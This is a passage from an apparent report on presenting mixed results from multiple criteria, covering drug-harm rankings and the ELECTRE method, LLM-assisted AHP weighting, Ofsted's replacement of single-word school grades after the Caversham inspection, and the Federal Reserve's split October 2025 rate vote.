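Caulkins and colleagues propose presenting the harms separately, in a matrix with a column for each kind of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one under the present law and one under the proposed change. This is harder for analysts, who must forecast the effects of a law that does not yet exist. It also leaves the weighing to politicians, who may do it badly or without explaining how. Scores from 0 to 100 in the cells would tempt readers to add them up, but Caulkins and colleagues use words in their example. They write that heroin kills many people by overdose but does little damage to the organs, while few people die of a nicotine overdose but smoking kills hundreds of thousands through cancer and heart disease.

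Nutt replied in "Let not the best be the enemy of the good". Medical Xpress describes the reply as a defence of the 2007 model and quotes his view that the analysis "ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful". He also argued that every decision to classify a drug already reduces its harms to one point on a scale, so politicians are used to such estimates. This argument has some merit, because British law puts each controlled drug into one of three classes, and a minister who refuses to combine the harms explicitly will still combine them when choosing the class. The panel at least wrote its weights down, which is why Caulkins and colleagues could attack them. But the reply does not address the mixing of individual and national harm, or the point that governments choose between laws. In their rejoinder, the critics called the public's difficulty in handling several dimensions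 "a hurdle to overcome".

Other researchers in the exchange thought the dispute was irrelevant because governments were ignoring the evidence anyway. Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall predicted a "quantum leap of progress" in any country that used the scales, despite their flaws. The British government did not adopt them. The panel's scores were almost unrelated to the drugs' legal classification (a correlation of 0.04), and alcohol remains legal while heroin remains in the most serious class. Nutt and colleagues present this mismatch as a finding about the law. If Caulkins and colleagues are right, the mismatch alone isn't evidence of bad law, because the law was never meant to follow the total harm each drug does at present.

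### Other panels, other countries

*Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* (Näslund, Ott and colleagues, 2026) lists four panel rankings that used this approach, for Britain (2010), the European Union (2015), Australia (2019) and New Zealand (2023). Alcohol ranked as the most harmful drug overall in all four. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because one senior author took part in every study and the later panels largely reused the British criteria. When German researchers sent questionnaires to addiction specialists instead, alcohol came fourth, behind crack, methamphetamine and heroin. It came fifth when they asked drug users.

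*The Australian drug harms ranking study* (2019) followed the British method in its main analysis and addressed the complaint about popularity with a second analysis that allowed for how many people use each drug. Alcohol stayed first in the second analysis, but cigarettes rose to second and heroin dropped to fifth, behind methamphetamine and cannabis. Alcohol's first place therefore holds up against one of the strongest objections to it, although the order of the drugs below it does not.

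The New Zealand panel added "spiritual harm" and "intergenerational harm" to the criteria to reflect a Māori view of the world, and it ranked the drugs separately for people aged 12 to 17. Cannabis ranked ninth for the whole population and sixth for the younger group. The study's leader, Rose Crossin, writes in *A drug harms ranking study for Aotearoa New Zealand* that much of the harm, such as lost jobs and criminal records, came from the drugs' legal status. She attributes the higher scores for cannabis largely to current policy. A minister who cited those scores as a reason to keep cannabis illegal would be arguing in a circle, because the ban helped to produce them.

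A different New Zealand project ranked alcohol sixth. Massey University's *A new index challenges common beliefs about drug use and harm* explains that its index measures risk to the individual, not total harm to society. Both findings can be true of the same country, so an AI system that retrieves both should not report them as conflicting evidence.

### Outranking: a method that can decline to rank

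Unlike a weighted sum, outranking methods can return a verdict of "incomparable". Bernard Roy developed the first of them, ELECTRE, in the 1960s. For each pair of drugs, the analyst tests the claim that the first is at least as harmful as the second. Support for the claim is the total weight of the criteria on which it holds, ignoring differences too small to matter. The first drug outranks the second if this support reaches a set threshold, unless the first is so much less harmful on some criterion that the claim is vetoed. Two drugs are level if each outranks the other, and incomparable if neither does.

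The 2010 results are enough for a rough trial with two criteria, harm to users and harm to others. Dividing the part scores by the panel's weights puts them back on a scale from 0 to 100. Alcohol then scores 57 for harm to users and 85 for harm to others, heroin 74 and 39, crack 80 and 31, methamphetamine 70 and 2, and tobacco 37 and 17. The trial uses a threshold of 60% of the weight, ignores any difference under 10 points, and leaves out the veto for now.

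| Pair | Support for the first being at least as harmful | Support for the second being at least as harmful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol and tobacco | 100% | 0% | Alcohol is more harmful |
| Heroin and crack | 100% | 100% | Level |
| Alcohol and heroin | 54% | 46% | Incomparable |
| Alcohol and crack | 54% | 46% | Incomparable |
| Alcohol and methamphetamine | 54% | 46% | Incomparable |

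The weighted sum gave alcohol 72, heroin 55 and crack 54. The table shows a difference that these totals hide. Heroin and crack do similar amounts of harm to users and to bystanders, so it is fair to call them level. Alcohol and heroin do different sorts of harm, and whether one is worse depends on how harm to users is weighed against harm to bystanders, which this method leaves open.

In the last row, alcohol scores 83 points higher than methamphetamine on harm to others and 13 points lower on harm to users. Many people would find that comparison easy, but ELECTRE counts which criteria favour each drug and mostly ignores by how much. An analysis with all 16 criteria would be less crude, but it would also tend to ignore the size of the differences.

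The analyst also has to choose the thresholds. If the required support falls from 60% to 50%, alcohol outranks heroin, crack and methamphetamine, as it did in the original verdict. If the analyst then adds a veto that stops a drug from outranking any other that is more than 20 points worse for its users, alcohol no longer outranks crack (a gap of 24 points) but still outranks heroin (17). An AI advisor that reported "incomparable" without its thresholds would hide as much as one that reported "72" without its weights.

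### Language models that supply the weights

The simplest way to get a ranking from an LLM is to ask for one, as Näslund and colleagues did in 2023 when they gave ChatGPT-4 a survey that 110 Swedish medical students also took. ChatGPT and the students both rated heroin, crack and fentanyl as the most harmful to users. ChatGPT tied alcohol with amphetamines for fifth place, close to the expert panels' ranking, while the students put alcohol tenth. ChatGPT also agreed closely with the panels that alcohol does the most harm to society.

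The agreement is weak evidence that ChatGPT's judgement was good. Näslund and colleagues suggest that its low ratings for psychedelics may reflect the published expert assessments, and the same could be true of its rating for alcohol. The survey defined harm to users as a mixture of death, illness, addiction, crime and lost relationships, and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. A reader would not see the weights behind that rating, some of which may come from a meeting in June 2010.

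Other researchers have had LLMs carry out a formal method step by step, mostly the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a kind of MCDA that derives weights from comparisons between pairs of criteria. A person or model rates how many times more important one criterion is than another, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). Unlike swing weighting, AHP doesn't require the question to mention how far the options differ on each criterion, so the person or model can easily ignore those differences.

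AHP does include a consistency test. If safety is three times as important as cost, and cost is twice as important as speed, then safety should be six times as important as speed. A consistency ratio of 0 means that all the comparisons agree, and the usual limit is 0.1. If somebody gave the first two answers and then called safety and speed equally important, the ratio would be about 0.32, and they would have to revise their answers. But answers that made speed six times as important as safety would pass if they were consistent with each other, because the test doesn't measure whether the priorities suit the people affected.

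In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) had LLMs carry out every step of the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP): choosing the criteria, comparing them, deriving the weights, scoring the options and picking one. On 60 legal questions, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 73.3% of the time without AHP and 81.7% of the time with a team of AI agents that divided up the steps, a gain of about five questions. Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, fell from 68.3% to 53.3% when it followed AHP instructions, and to 43.3% when it worked through the steps one at a time. All four models tested were small and well behind the best models of 2026, so the losses may be weak evidence about current systems.

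The choice of questions limits the result more than the choice of models does. The legal questions, such as which category of trademark the word "Salt" belongs to, have an answer key, so a model's weights can be judged by whether they lead to the right answer. No answer key exists for whether a death from overdose matters more than a burglary, and good marks on the legal questions are no reason to trust a model's weights on that comparison.

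*Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that builds an AHP model from a collection of documents and gets the weights from a committee of LLMs. Several agents compare the criteria independently, and the system averages their answers. A "leader" agent then adds instructions, such as that safety should matter significantly more than cost, and an algorithm finds the consistent weights that best fit the average while satisfying those instructions. The stated aim is "objective weights". Averaging can remove random variation between the agents but not a bias they share, and the leader, whose instructions override their average, is also an LLM. The procedure resembles Nutt's workshop with LLMs in place of the experts, but outsiders could at least ask the experts about their values.

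A few months later, the same team took a different approach in *CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), where they treat the LLM's model as a draft. They did so because they found that only 57.3% of the sets of comparisons that LLMs produced were consistent enough to use, and that in their case studies the LLM's first list of criteria covered less than 60% of the material in the product reviews it was meant to summarise. The user can add criteria that the LLM missed and raise or lower the weights, and the system adjusts the comparisons to keep them consistent. The scores that describe the evidence stay separate from the weights, so a design team that cares about colour and a finance department that wants fast double-sided printing can get different rankings of printers from the same reviews.

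A drug ranking could work the same way. The panel's 320 scores would stay fixed unless new evidence came in, and a minister, a doctor or a voter could enter their own weights and see whether alcohol still came first. The support for this design is thin so far. The CritLens user study had eight participants, and Wu and colleagues built the tool for purchases such as office equipment and hotel rooms. When a procurement officer sets the weights for a printer, colleagues can complain about the result, but a minister's weights for drug harms would apply to millions of people who had no part in choosing them. The minister would therefore need to publish the weights with the ranking.

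## School inspection in England: replacing one grade with a report card

For many years Ofsted, the schools inspectorate for England, gave each state school an overall grade such as "good" or "inadequate". Like the British drugs panel, Ofsted published its method, but it did not calculate the grade as a weighted sum, and one bad result could decide it. The government abolished the overall grade in September 2024, and Ofsted now reports on each area of a school's work separately.

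### How inspectors arrived at one grade

Under the edition of Ofsted's *School inspection handbook* in use in August 2022, inspectors graded four areas: the quality of education, behaviour and attitudes, personal development, and leadership and management. They graded each area outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. They also decided whether the school's arrangements for protecting pupils from harm, known as safeguarding, were effective. A set of conditions then determined the overall grade.

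| Overall grade | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Outstanding | Quality of education is outstanding, and so are the other areas (exceptionally, one may be good). Safeguarding is effective. |
| Good | Quality of education is at least good, and so are the other areas (exceptionally, one may require improvement). Safeguarding is effective. |
| Requires improvement | At least one area requires improvement, other than in exceptional cases. Any weaknesses in safeguarding are minor and easy to fix. |
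| Inadequate | At least one area is inadequate, or safeguarding is ineffective. |

A school received the lowest overall grade if any one area was graded "inadequate", whatever its strengths elsewhere. Meeting a single "inadequate" criterion could be enough for an area to get that grade, so one failing could determine the grade of the whole school.

Three invented schools show how this differs from an average. Outstanding counts as 1, good as 2, requires improvement as 3 and inadequate as 4.

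| School | Grades in the four areas | Average | Ofsted's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 2.5 | Inadequate |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | Inadequate |
| C | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.5 | Requires improvement |

The average separates A from B but gives A the same score as C, where nothing is seriously wrong. Ofsted's rule does separate A from C, but A and B get the same label. Such a rule makes sense because excellent maths lessons don't make up for a failure to protect children. The veto in outranking methods works the same way, and could have stopped alcohol from outranking crack.

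The same grade that informed parents also had legal force. If Ofsted graded a council-maintained school inadequate, the education secretary normally had to order its conversion into an academy, a state school that a trust runs independently of the council.

### Caversham Primary School

Inspectors visited Caversham Primary School in Reading on 15 and 16 November 2022. The school had held an outstanding grade since 2009. The inspectors graded its quality of education, behaviour and personal development good, but they found safeguarding ineffective and graded leadership and management inadequate. The overall grade was therefore inadequate.

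The head teacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life on 8 January 2023, before Ofsted published the report. After an inquest, Heidi Connor, the senior coroner for Berkshire, concluded in *Ruth Perry* (2023) that the inspection had contributed to her death. Connor's concerns included the confidentiality rules and how inspectors had conducted parts of the visit, as well as the grade.

She described two hypothetical schools, much like A and B above, that would both be graded "inadequate". One was good in all areas except for safeguarding problems that it could fix quickly, and the other was "dreadful in all respects". Both could face conversion to an academy and job losses. At Caversham, the inspection team's longest estimate for fixing the problems was 30 working days. *Caversham Primary School*, Ofsted's page for the school, dates the "inadequate" report to 21 March 2023, four months after the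 visit. A parent who read it that day could have been reading about problems that no longer existed. Inspectors returned in June and graded every area good.

Connor also pointed out that the system did not weigh a simple message for parents against teachers' welfare. A verdict can also harm the people it describes, but debates about how to report mixed results usually focus on the reader.

Ofsted's *Prevention of Future Deaths Report (Regulation 28)* (2024) accepted that one grade should not hide the difference between Connor's two schools. Ofsted's early changes kept the single grade. Schools could correct minor administrative failings during the inspection, and inspectors would return within three months to a school that was good apart from safeguarding. From April 2023, inspectors also had to call a national duty desk before finding safeguarding ineffective. In the autumn term of 2023,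 the desk took calls about 269 schools, 17 of which eventually failed. Ofsted cautions that the other 252 would not all have failed without the desk. Still, inspectors were often unsure about a judgement that would have decided the whole grade.

Ofsted could have kept its rule and printed the reason next to the grade: "Inadequate, because of safeguarding failings that should take no more than 30 working days to fix. Education, behaviour and personal development are good." This would have helped parents, but it might not have eased the pressure on staff, because the academy order would still have followed. An AI advisor that lets one bad indicator override the rest should also give the reason next to its overall rating and report the other results.

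### From one grade to a report card

The government ended overall grades for state schools at the start of September 2024. The Department for Education's *Removal of Ofsted single word judgements* (2024) cites Ofsted research in which fewer than four in ten parents and 29% of teachers supported overall grades. Inspectors still graded the same four areas, and the department told parents to compare schools on each. Schools kept their old overall grade until their next inspection, so some parents were choosing between a school with an overall grade and one without.

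Ofsted introduced the report card on 10 November 2025. It grades each area on a five-point scale: urgent improvement, needs attention, expected standard, strong standard and exceptional. *Ofsted report cards revealed*, by Lydia Chantler-Hicks of Schools Week, lists the six main areas as leadership and governance, curriculum and teaching, achievement, attendance and behaviour, personal development and well-being, and inclusion, which covers support for disadvantaged pupils and those with special educational needs. Schools with early years or post-16 provision also receive grades for those. Safeguarding is judged separately as "met" or "not met". Each grade comes with a written explanation.

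| | Until September 2024 | September 2024 to November 2025 | Since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | Yes | No | No |
| Main areas | Four, on a four-point scale | The same four | Six, on a five-point scale |
| What brings official attention | An overall grade of inadequate, among other things | Any inadequate area, or ineffective safeguarding | Any area below the expected standard, among other things |

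As the last row shows, part of the old rule survived when Ofsted stopped giving an overall grade. Ofsted's *Summary of changes* says that one inadequate area, or ineffective safeguarding, still puts a school in a formal category of concern. Under the new system, one "needs attention" grade is enough to trigger a monitoring inspection. Officials still have to decide whether to intervene, so they need a rule that combines the separate grades, even if parents never see the result as a label.

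Chantler-Hicks reports in *More schools get positive Ofsted scores after headline grades ditched* that larger shares of schools were graded good or outstanding for behaviour, personal development and leadership in the first figures after the overall grade ended. Inspectors may have felt freer to give each area the grade it deserved, or they may have become more generous. But grades were already rising, and the mix of schools changes from year to year, so the figures can't show which explanation is right.

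### What parents and teachers thought of the plan

Ofsted consulted for 12 weeks from February 2025 and received more than 6,500 responses. In a separate YouGov poll, nearly seven in ten parents preferred the new report cards to the existing reports, 15% preferred the existing reports, and almost nine in ten called the cards easy to understand. The poll is good evidence that parents like the cards but weaker evidence that they understand them, because people can misread a page they find easy.

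Organisations representing teachers and heads criticised the plan. Ofsted cut the number of areas and renamed the grades, but it kept the five-point scale. It had also commissioned an independent assessment of the plan's effect on wellbeing from Sinéad McBrearty, who runs the charity Education Support. Before any school had been through the new inspection, she predicted that the cards would increase stress and workload in schools. This was awkward for Ofsted because a head teacher's death had prompted the reform. Ofsted responded by adding an inspector to each team, so that the lead inspector could spend more time with school leaders.

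Chantler-Hicks quotes Paul Whiteman, leader of the head teachers' union NAHT, who called the assessment "frankly damning". Daniel Kebede of the National Education Union expected several grades to bring "more ranking and competition" than one. Pepe Di'Iasio of ASCL, another union for school leaders, doubted that inspectors could apply a five-point scale reliably in a two-day visit.

His doubt matters more when one low grade has consequences. Suppose a school meets the expected standard in all six areas, and inspectors wrongly mark down any given area 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong low grade is

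1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

With four areas it would be about 19%. The true figures are probably lower, because the same team grades every area and its errors are likely to coincide. Nobody has published the real error rate, so the 5% is only illustrative. However, a mistake about attendance now affects one line of the card, while under the old system it could lower the whole school's grade. A monitoring visit is also much milder than an academy order.

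Ofsted plans to check consistency by sending a senior inspector to shadow a sample of inspections and comparing that inspector's initial views with the team's. It has also promised an external review of the new system.

### The first year of report cards

Ofsted published the first cards in January 2026, and most of the evidence since then has come from Ofsted. Its paper *The 'achievement' grade, attainment data and schools in challenging circumstances* analyses the first 921 schools with a card, about 4% of state schools. Ofsted warns that these schools are not representative and that the results support no firm conclusions about schools in general. Its annual report for 2025–26 describes regular feedback that the new process is fairer and "more human", but this is weak evidence because Ofsted is summarising feedback on its own work.

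Education Business' *Ofsted releases first annual report since new framework* gives a figure of 220 complaints for 4,640 school inspection activities in 2025–26, or about 5%. This figure does not measure the report cards, because the year includes inspections from before their introduction in November.

The University of Birmingham's policy brief *Ofsted Report Cards* draws on 435 documents and on discussions with 48 people from inspectorates, schools and other bodies. It concludes that the cards could make inspection clearer, but that the government and Ofsted should first deal with the fear that has built up around inspection over 15 years. If that is right, changing how results are presented may do little for teachers while the consequences of a bad result stay the same.

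### Putting the overall score back

Parents who want a single number for a school can still find one. Schoolsmith's *Caversham Primary School, Reading RG4* gives the school a "Schoolsmith Score" of 71 and places it in the top 1–2% in the country. Find Great Schools' *Caversham Primary School* ranks it fifth of 39 primary schools in Reading. Neither figure comes from a report card, because Caversham was last inspected in 2023 and doesn't have one yet. The two sites show that others will publish a single score even if the inspectorate doesn't, and that score may be harder to challenge than Ofsted's old grade, which at least followed a public rule.

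Readers can also build a score from the card itself. The Key's *What schools can learn from Ofsted report cards so far* (2026), an analysis of 206 cards by a company that advises school leaders, describes the grades as a "traffic-light" system. Colours are easy to count, and a parent who counts the good ones gives every area equal weight, so the result depends heavily on which areas get their own grade. Ofsted had planned separate grades for attendance and for behaviour and attitudes, but it merged them after the consultation. The two subjects therefore add one colour to the count instead of two, although that was not the purpose of the merger.

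An AI system that uses a report card to answer the question "Is this a good school?" is also combining the report card's areas into an overall score. It should say which areas it relied on, or ask the family what matters most to them.

### Testing whether readers can use separate results

Researchers have run randomised experiments on presenting measures separately, though not with Ofsted's report cards. In *Nudging Parents to Choose Better Schools*, Glazerman, Nichols-Barrer and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,500 American parents with household incomes below $40,000. Each parent saw one of 72 versions of a website describing the same 16 fictional primary schools, then named three favourites and answered nine factual questions. The schools differed in distance from home, test results, safety and resources, and none was best at everything. The nearest, for example, had poor test results.

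The 72 versions combined five design choices. Each version showed test results and safety as numbers alone, numbers with letter grades, or numbers with bar graphs. It showed 4 measures per school, 22, or 4 with the rest a click away, and it initially sorted schools by distance or by test results. Some versions also gave a district average, and some included other parents' ratings.

The order of the list had the clearest effect. Anyone could re-sort it with a click, but parents who first saw the schools sorted by test results chose schools that scored 5 percentile points higher on average and were 2.3 miles from home, compared with 1.7 miles for the other parents.

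Letter grades, which appeared only for test results and safety, also moved parents' choices towards schools that did well on those two measures and slightly away from schools that were close or well equipped. An earlier study by Jacobsen, Snyder and Saultz, which Glazerman and colleagues cite, found that letter grades made the differences between schools look larger than other formats did.

Most of the extra information in the 22-measure version concerned resources, such as the number of laptops. Parents who saw this version chose schools that were better resourced by 0.27 standard deviations, even though the schools' order on resources was the same in both versions. Showing several measures of one quality in effect gave it more weight in parents' choices.

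These influences add up. The design that most favoured test results led parents to schools 19 percentile points higher than the design that least favoured them. Presenting measures separately therefore still influences the reader's choice. An AI advisor that told the official about four measures of access to the evening clinics and one of cost would probably tilt the official towards keeping the clinics open, even without giving a verdict.

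The parents mostly understood what they saw, but they did not understand the pages they liked more any better. They answered 75% of the factual questions correctly when the page showed only numbers and 72% when it added graphs, yet they were slightly more satisfied with the graphs. Adding other parents' ratings raised satisfaction from 89% to 92% but did not improve understanding. Ofsted's polling asked parents what they preferred and found easy, so it could not have detected this kind of gap between satisfaction and understanding.

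The smaller effects are less certain. Glazerman and colleagues highlighted a result when they put the chance of a real effect above 70%, a lower threshold than the Oregon researchers used. When they reanalysed the understanding scores with a conventional test, only the advantage of plain numbers was statistically significant. The parents had also volunteered for an online panel and were choosing among invented schools, so the effects may be smaller when parents choose real schools for their children.

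Results from medicine are more encouraging. In 2009 the Dartmouth researchers Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of a "drug facts box", a table of what happens to people who take a drug and people who don't. According to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, adults aged 35 to 70 received printed advertisements for two drugs, with either the usual brief summary or facts boxes, and posted back answers to questions about them. The heartburn trial had 231 participants and the trial of heart drugs had 219.

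Dartmouth Medicine reports that in the heart trial, 72% of the people with the box correctly identified how much a cholesterol drug reduced the risk of a heart attack. Among those without it, only 9% did, and 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more. HCPLive quotes the researchers as saying that most people without the box also "made the wrong choice" of drug, while most people with it made the right one.

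The researchers could call a choice wrong only because one of the drugs was clearly better. Their trials show that ordinary readers can use a short table of numbers to find the better option when there is one, but not what readers do with a mixed result, such as when one drug prevents more heart attacks and the other has milder side effects.

Neither team compared separate results with a single overall grade. The 72 websites had no overall grade, and the drug trials compared a table with an advertiser's small print. It is still unknown whether English parents choose better without an overall grade.

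### One index or a dashboard

Statisticians have a similar argument about whether to assess countries with a composite index or a dashboard. A composite index combines several indicators into one number, as the United Nations' Human Development Index does with income, education and life expectancy. A dashboard shows the indicators side by side.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed arguments for and against combining indicators into a single index in its *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). According to the handbook, an index is easier to interpret than a long list of indicators, makes progress easier to track, and helps the public hold governments to account. But it can also lead to simplistic conclusions, hide serious failings in some areas, and provoke political disputes over which indicators to include and how to weight them. At Caversham, the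 overall grade hid the school's strengths instead.

Whether an index hides failings or strengths depends on how far a good score can make up for a bad one. In the handbook's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four. The ordinary average is 6 for both, because the 21 makes up for the three low scores. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, is about 2.1 for the first country and 6 for the second. A rule like Ofsted's, which uses only the worst score, gives 1 and 6. All three methods weight the indicators equally, so a reader who is told the weights still needs to know which method the advisor used.

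The economist Marc Fleurbaey, in *On dashboards and indicators* (2026), thinks decision makers should have both an index and a dashboard. Anyone who makes consistent decisions from a dashboard must be ranking its contents somehow, so a dashboard alone leaves decision makers to build the index themselves. An index alone is not enough either, because people need to see its components to learn why it fell and how to respond. England's reform supports his point about dashboards, since officials still needed a rule for combining the grades after they abolished the overall one.

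Fleurbaey also wants the index to come first. A committee that begins by listing areas everyone considers important usually ends up giving them equal weight, for want of a reason to do anything else. He would begin with a theory of what makes a society better off and derive the dashboard from it. One of his formulas is

W = [(u₁^(1−ρ) + u₂^(1−ρ) + … + uₙ^(1−ρ)) / n]^(1/(1−ρ))

where each *u* is one person's wellbeing, *n* is the number of people, and ρ (rho) expresses how much one dislikes inequality. W is the level of wellbeing that would be just as good for society if everybody had it.

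Suppose two people would have wellbeing of 10 and 30 under one policy, and 16 and 20 under another. If inequality doesn't matter (ρ = 0), W is the plain average, and the first policy scores higher, 20 to 18. If ρ is 2, the second scores higher, 17.8 to 15. The ranking switches when ρ is about 0.8.

The same calculation produces a small dashboard of averages and deductions for inequality. With ρ at 2, the first policy scores 15, which is its average of 20 less a quarter for inequality. The second scores 17.8, which is its average of 18 less about 1%. A reader can see which policy scores higher and why, which isn't possible with a list of areas that has no theory behind it.

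The argument's weak point is its assumption of consistency. The official who finds neither clinic arrangement better, even after a small improvement to one of them, has no complete ranking for an index to represent. Fleurbaey does allow for disagreement between people. He thinks no single index can suit a society whose members hold different views of justice, and he proposes a separate index and dashboard for each of four views: egalitarian, libertarian, meritocratic and utilitarian.

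These indexes could easily move in opposite directions. A simple version of the libertarian one measures the share of market income people keep after tax, focusing on those who keep the smallest share. A tax rise that paid for help to the poorest could therefore raise the egalitarian index and lower the libertarian one. The result would still be mixed, but a legislator may find it easier to say which view of justice she holds than to weight each of twenty indicators.

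## The Federal Reserve: reporting risks when inflation is high and employment weakens

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, forecasts inflation and unemployment separately, then makes a single decision about interest rates and names any members who vote against it. In autumn 2025, inflation was too high and the job market was weakening, so any decision would probably make one of these problems worse.

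### Two goals and one interest rate

Congress has told the Fed to promote maximum employment and stable prices, and the Fed defines stable prices as inflation of 2% a year. The law also mentions moderate long-term interest rates, but debate is nearly always about the first two goals. The Fed's main tool is the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. The Federal Open Market Committee, which has 12 votes, sets a target range for this rate. Raising the rate makes borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less, which slows both price rises and hiring, while lowering it has the opposite effect.

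In an ordinary recession, unemployment rises and inflation falls, so cutting interest rates helps the Federal Reserve with both of its goals, maximum employment and stable prices. The goals conflict when something such as a new tariff pushes up prices while employment weakens. Cutting rates then protects jobs but increases inflation, and raising them has the opposite effects.

Inflation and employment were both getting worse in autumn 2025, so the economy itself did not show a mixed result. A rate cut probably would, with more jobs and higher prices than if the committee left the rate alone. The committee had to rely on forecasts of those effects because it had no lottery like Oregon's to measure them.

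Economists often describe the choice with a loss function, which adds up the two misses:

L = (π − 2)² + λ(u − u*)²

Here π is inflation, *u* is unemployment, *u*\* is the lowest unemployment rate the economy can sustain without pushing up inflation, and λ (lambda) is the weight on unemployment. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than two misses half its size.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *u*\* is 4.2%. If the Fed holds its rate, inflation will be 2.6% and unemployment 4.7%. If it makes a series of cuts, inflation will be 2.9% and unemployment 4.4%. The loss is 0.36 + 0.25λ from holding and 0.81 + 0.04λ from cutting, so cutting is better when λ is above about 2.1. Now suppose the cuts would bring unemployment down only to 4.6%. Cutting is then better only when λ is above 5. A member with a λ of 3 should vote to cut in the first case and hold in the second, so two members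 with identical priorities can vote differently because they disagree about what the cuts would do. We can't tell from their votes alone whether they disagree about priorities or about the effects of the cuts.

### The vote of October 2025

According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2025), staff estimated that inflation had reached 2.8% in September, half a point higher than a year earlier. The job market was cooling gradually, but a government shutdown had delayed much of the official data. In its statement of 29 October, the Federal Reserve (2025) judged that the risks to employment had grown and cut its target range for interest rates by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75% and 4%.

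Ten members voted for the cut. Stephen Miran wanted a half-point cut, and Kansas City Fed president Jeffrey Schmid wanted no change. Members had not dissented in opposite directions at the same meeting since September 2019 (CME Group, 2025).

Schmid explained himself in a short statement the Kansas City Fed published the same week. He thought the job market was largely in balance and inflation was still too high. He also doubted that a quarter-point cut would do much for jobs, because he thought the weakness came mostly from changes in technology and demographics, which cheaper borrowing would not reverse. But he thought the cut could affect inflation for a long time if it made people question the Fed's commitment to its 2% inflation target.

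Most of this argument is about facts. Schmid's case resembles the second version of the invented example, in which a rate cut adds little employment, and someone who cares a great deal about jobs could accept his argument. A reader who saw only his vote might well have concluded that he cared less about unemployment than his colleagues did.

### A rule without weights

The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) states that when the goals conflict, the committee "follows a balanced approach in promoting them", taking into account how far each indicator is from its goal and how long each is likely to take to return. The Federal Reserve's *Q&As* (2025) give high unemployment with high inflation as an example of such a conflict.

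The rule doesn't specify λ, so a member could count a point of unemployment the same as a point of inflation, or twice as much, and call either approach "balanced." Inflation in September 2025 was 0.8 points above its goal, but the distance between employment and its goal is unknown. The Fed says that maximum employment is not directly measurable, and it sets no figure for it.

The time horizons were also open to argument. The staff expected tariffs to raise inflation in 2025 and 2026 and their effect to fade after that, which favoured cutting rates. Schmid could reply that inflation had already been above 2% for more than four years. The Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee announces approval of updates to its Statement* (2025) records the committee's unanimous approval of the revised document in August, two months before the split vote.

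Under the rule, the committee still can't ignore either goal, and critics know which questions to ask. An AI advisor instructed to "balance" a client's objectives would be in much the same position as the committee, and would have to get the weight of each objective from a source other than that instruction.

### The layers of the report

| Layer | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast for each indicator | June 2026: inflation of 3.6% and unemployment of 4.3% at the end of the year | How much each counts |
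| Each policymaker's forecast of the interest rate, without names | June 2026: nine expected a rise, eight no change and one a cut | The forecasts of inflation and employment behind each one |
| Balance of risks | October 2025: risks to both goals, with the risk to employment growing | The size of either risk |
| Decision | October 2025: a quarter-point cut | The reasons of individual members |
| Named dissents | October 2025: Miran for a larger cut, Schmid for none | Why they dissented |

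The June figures come from Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*. Four times a year, all 19 policymakers, including those without a vote that year, may submit forecasts. The chart of their interest-rate forecasts is called the dot plot. Saphir notes that policymakers themselves consider it a flaw that nobody can match a dot to the same person's forecasts for jobs and inflation. With that link, outsiders could at least estimate how that policymaker was weighing jobs against inflation.

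The medians can also mislead readers who combine them. Suppose one member forecasts 2.5% inflation and 4.8% unemployment, a second forecasts 3.0% and 4.2%, and a third forecasts 3.5% and 4.5%. The medians are 3.0% inflation and 4.5% unemployment, a combination that none of them predicted. An AI system that takes the median for each indicator from several reports can also produce a combination that none of the reports predicted.

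A central forecast doesn't show the balance of risks around it. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve staff expected unemployment to decline gradually after the end of the year, but they thought that if this forecast was wrong, the job market would more likely turn out worse than better. A report with only the central forecast would have given little reason for an interest rate cut to protect jobs.

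Because the Fed names dissenters, outsiders can follow one person's reasoning from meeting to meeting. After the December meeting, Schmid (2025) wrote that his views had not fundamentally changed since October, and anyone could compare the two statements. AI systems that use several agents tend to average out such differences, as the Doc2AHP committee did with its weights. These systems could instead report the minority's answer and reasons. But their designers would first need to rerun the agents to see whether the dissent recurs, because an LLM's dissent may be random variation and no official has to defend it afterwards.

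### How investors read it

The forecasts published in September 2025 pointed to quarter-point cuts in October and December, as The Standard's *Feds Powell strikes middle path on inflation jobs as others take sides* reported. By the afternoon of the October meeting, investors put the chance of a December cut above 90%. Jerome Powell, then the Fed chair, told reporters that a December cut was "not a foregone conclusion, far from it". Bloomberg's *Fed Cuts Rates, Powell Signals December Move ‘Far From’ Certain* (2025) reports that bond yields and the dollar jumped. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Rattled as Powell Downplays Next Move* (2025) quotes him as saying that the committee had "strongly differing views" about December.

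Investors seem to have treated a central forecast almost as a promise. The Fed did cut rates in December, to between 3.5% and 3.75%, so they were right about the outcome but perhaps too sure of it. Powell (2025), in *Chair Powell’s Press Conference*, again described risks in opposite directions and said there was "no risk-free path for policy". This describes the trade-off fairly, but it would have fitted a cut, a hold or a rise equally well.

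A single word can also imply a judgment. In April 2026 the committee left the rate unchanged, and its statement referred to "additional adjustments". Logan, in *Statement from Dallas Fed President Lorie Logan on FOMC dissent*, agreed with the decision but voted against the wording. The last three changes had all been cuts, so "additional" implied that the next one would be too. An AI advisor that writes "further savings" or "continued improvement" can slant a report in the same way without stating a view.

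### A shorter statement in 2026

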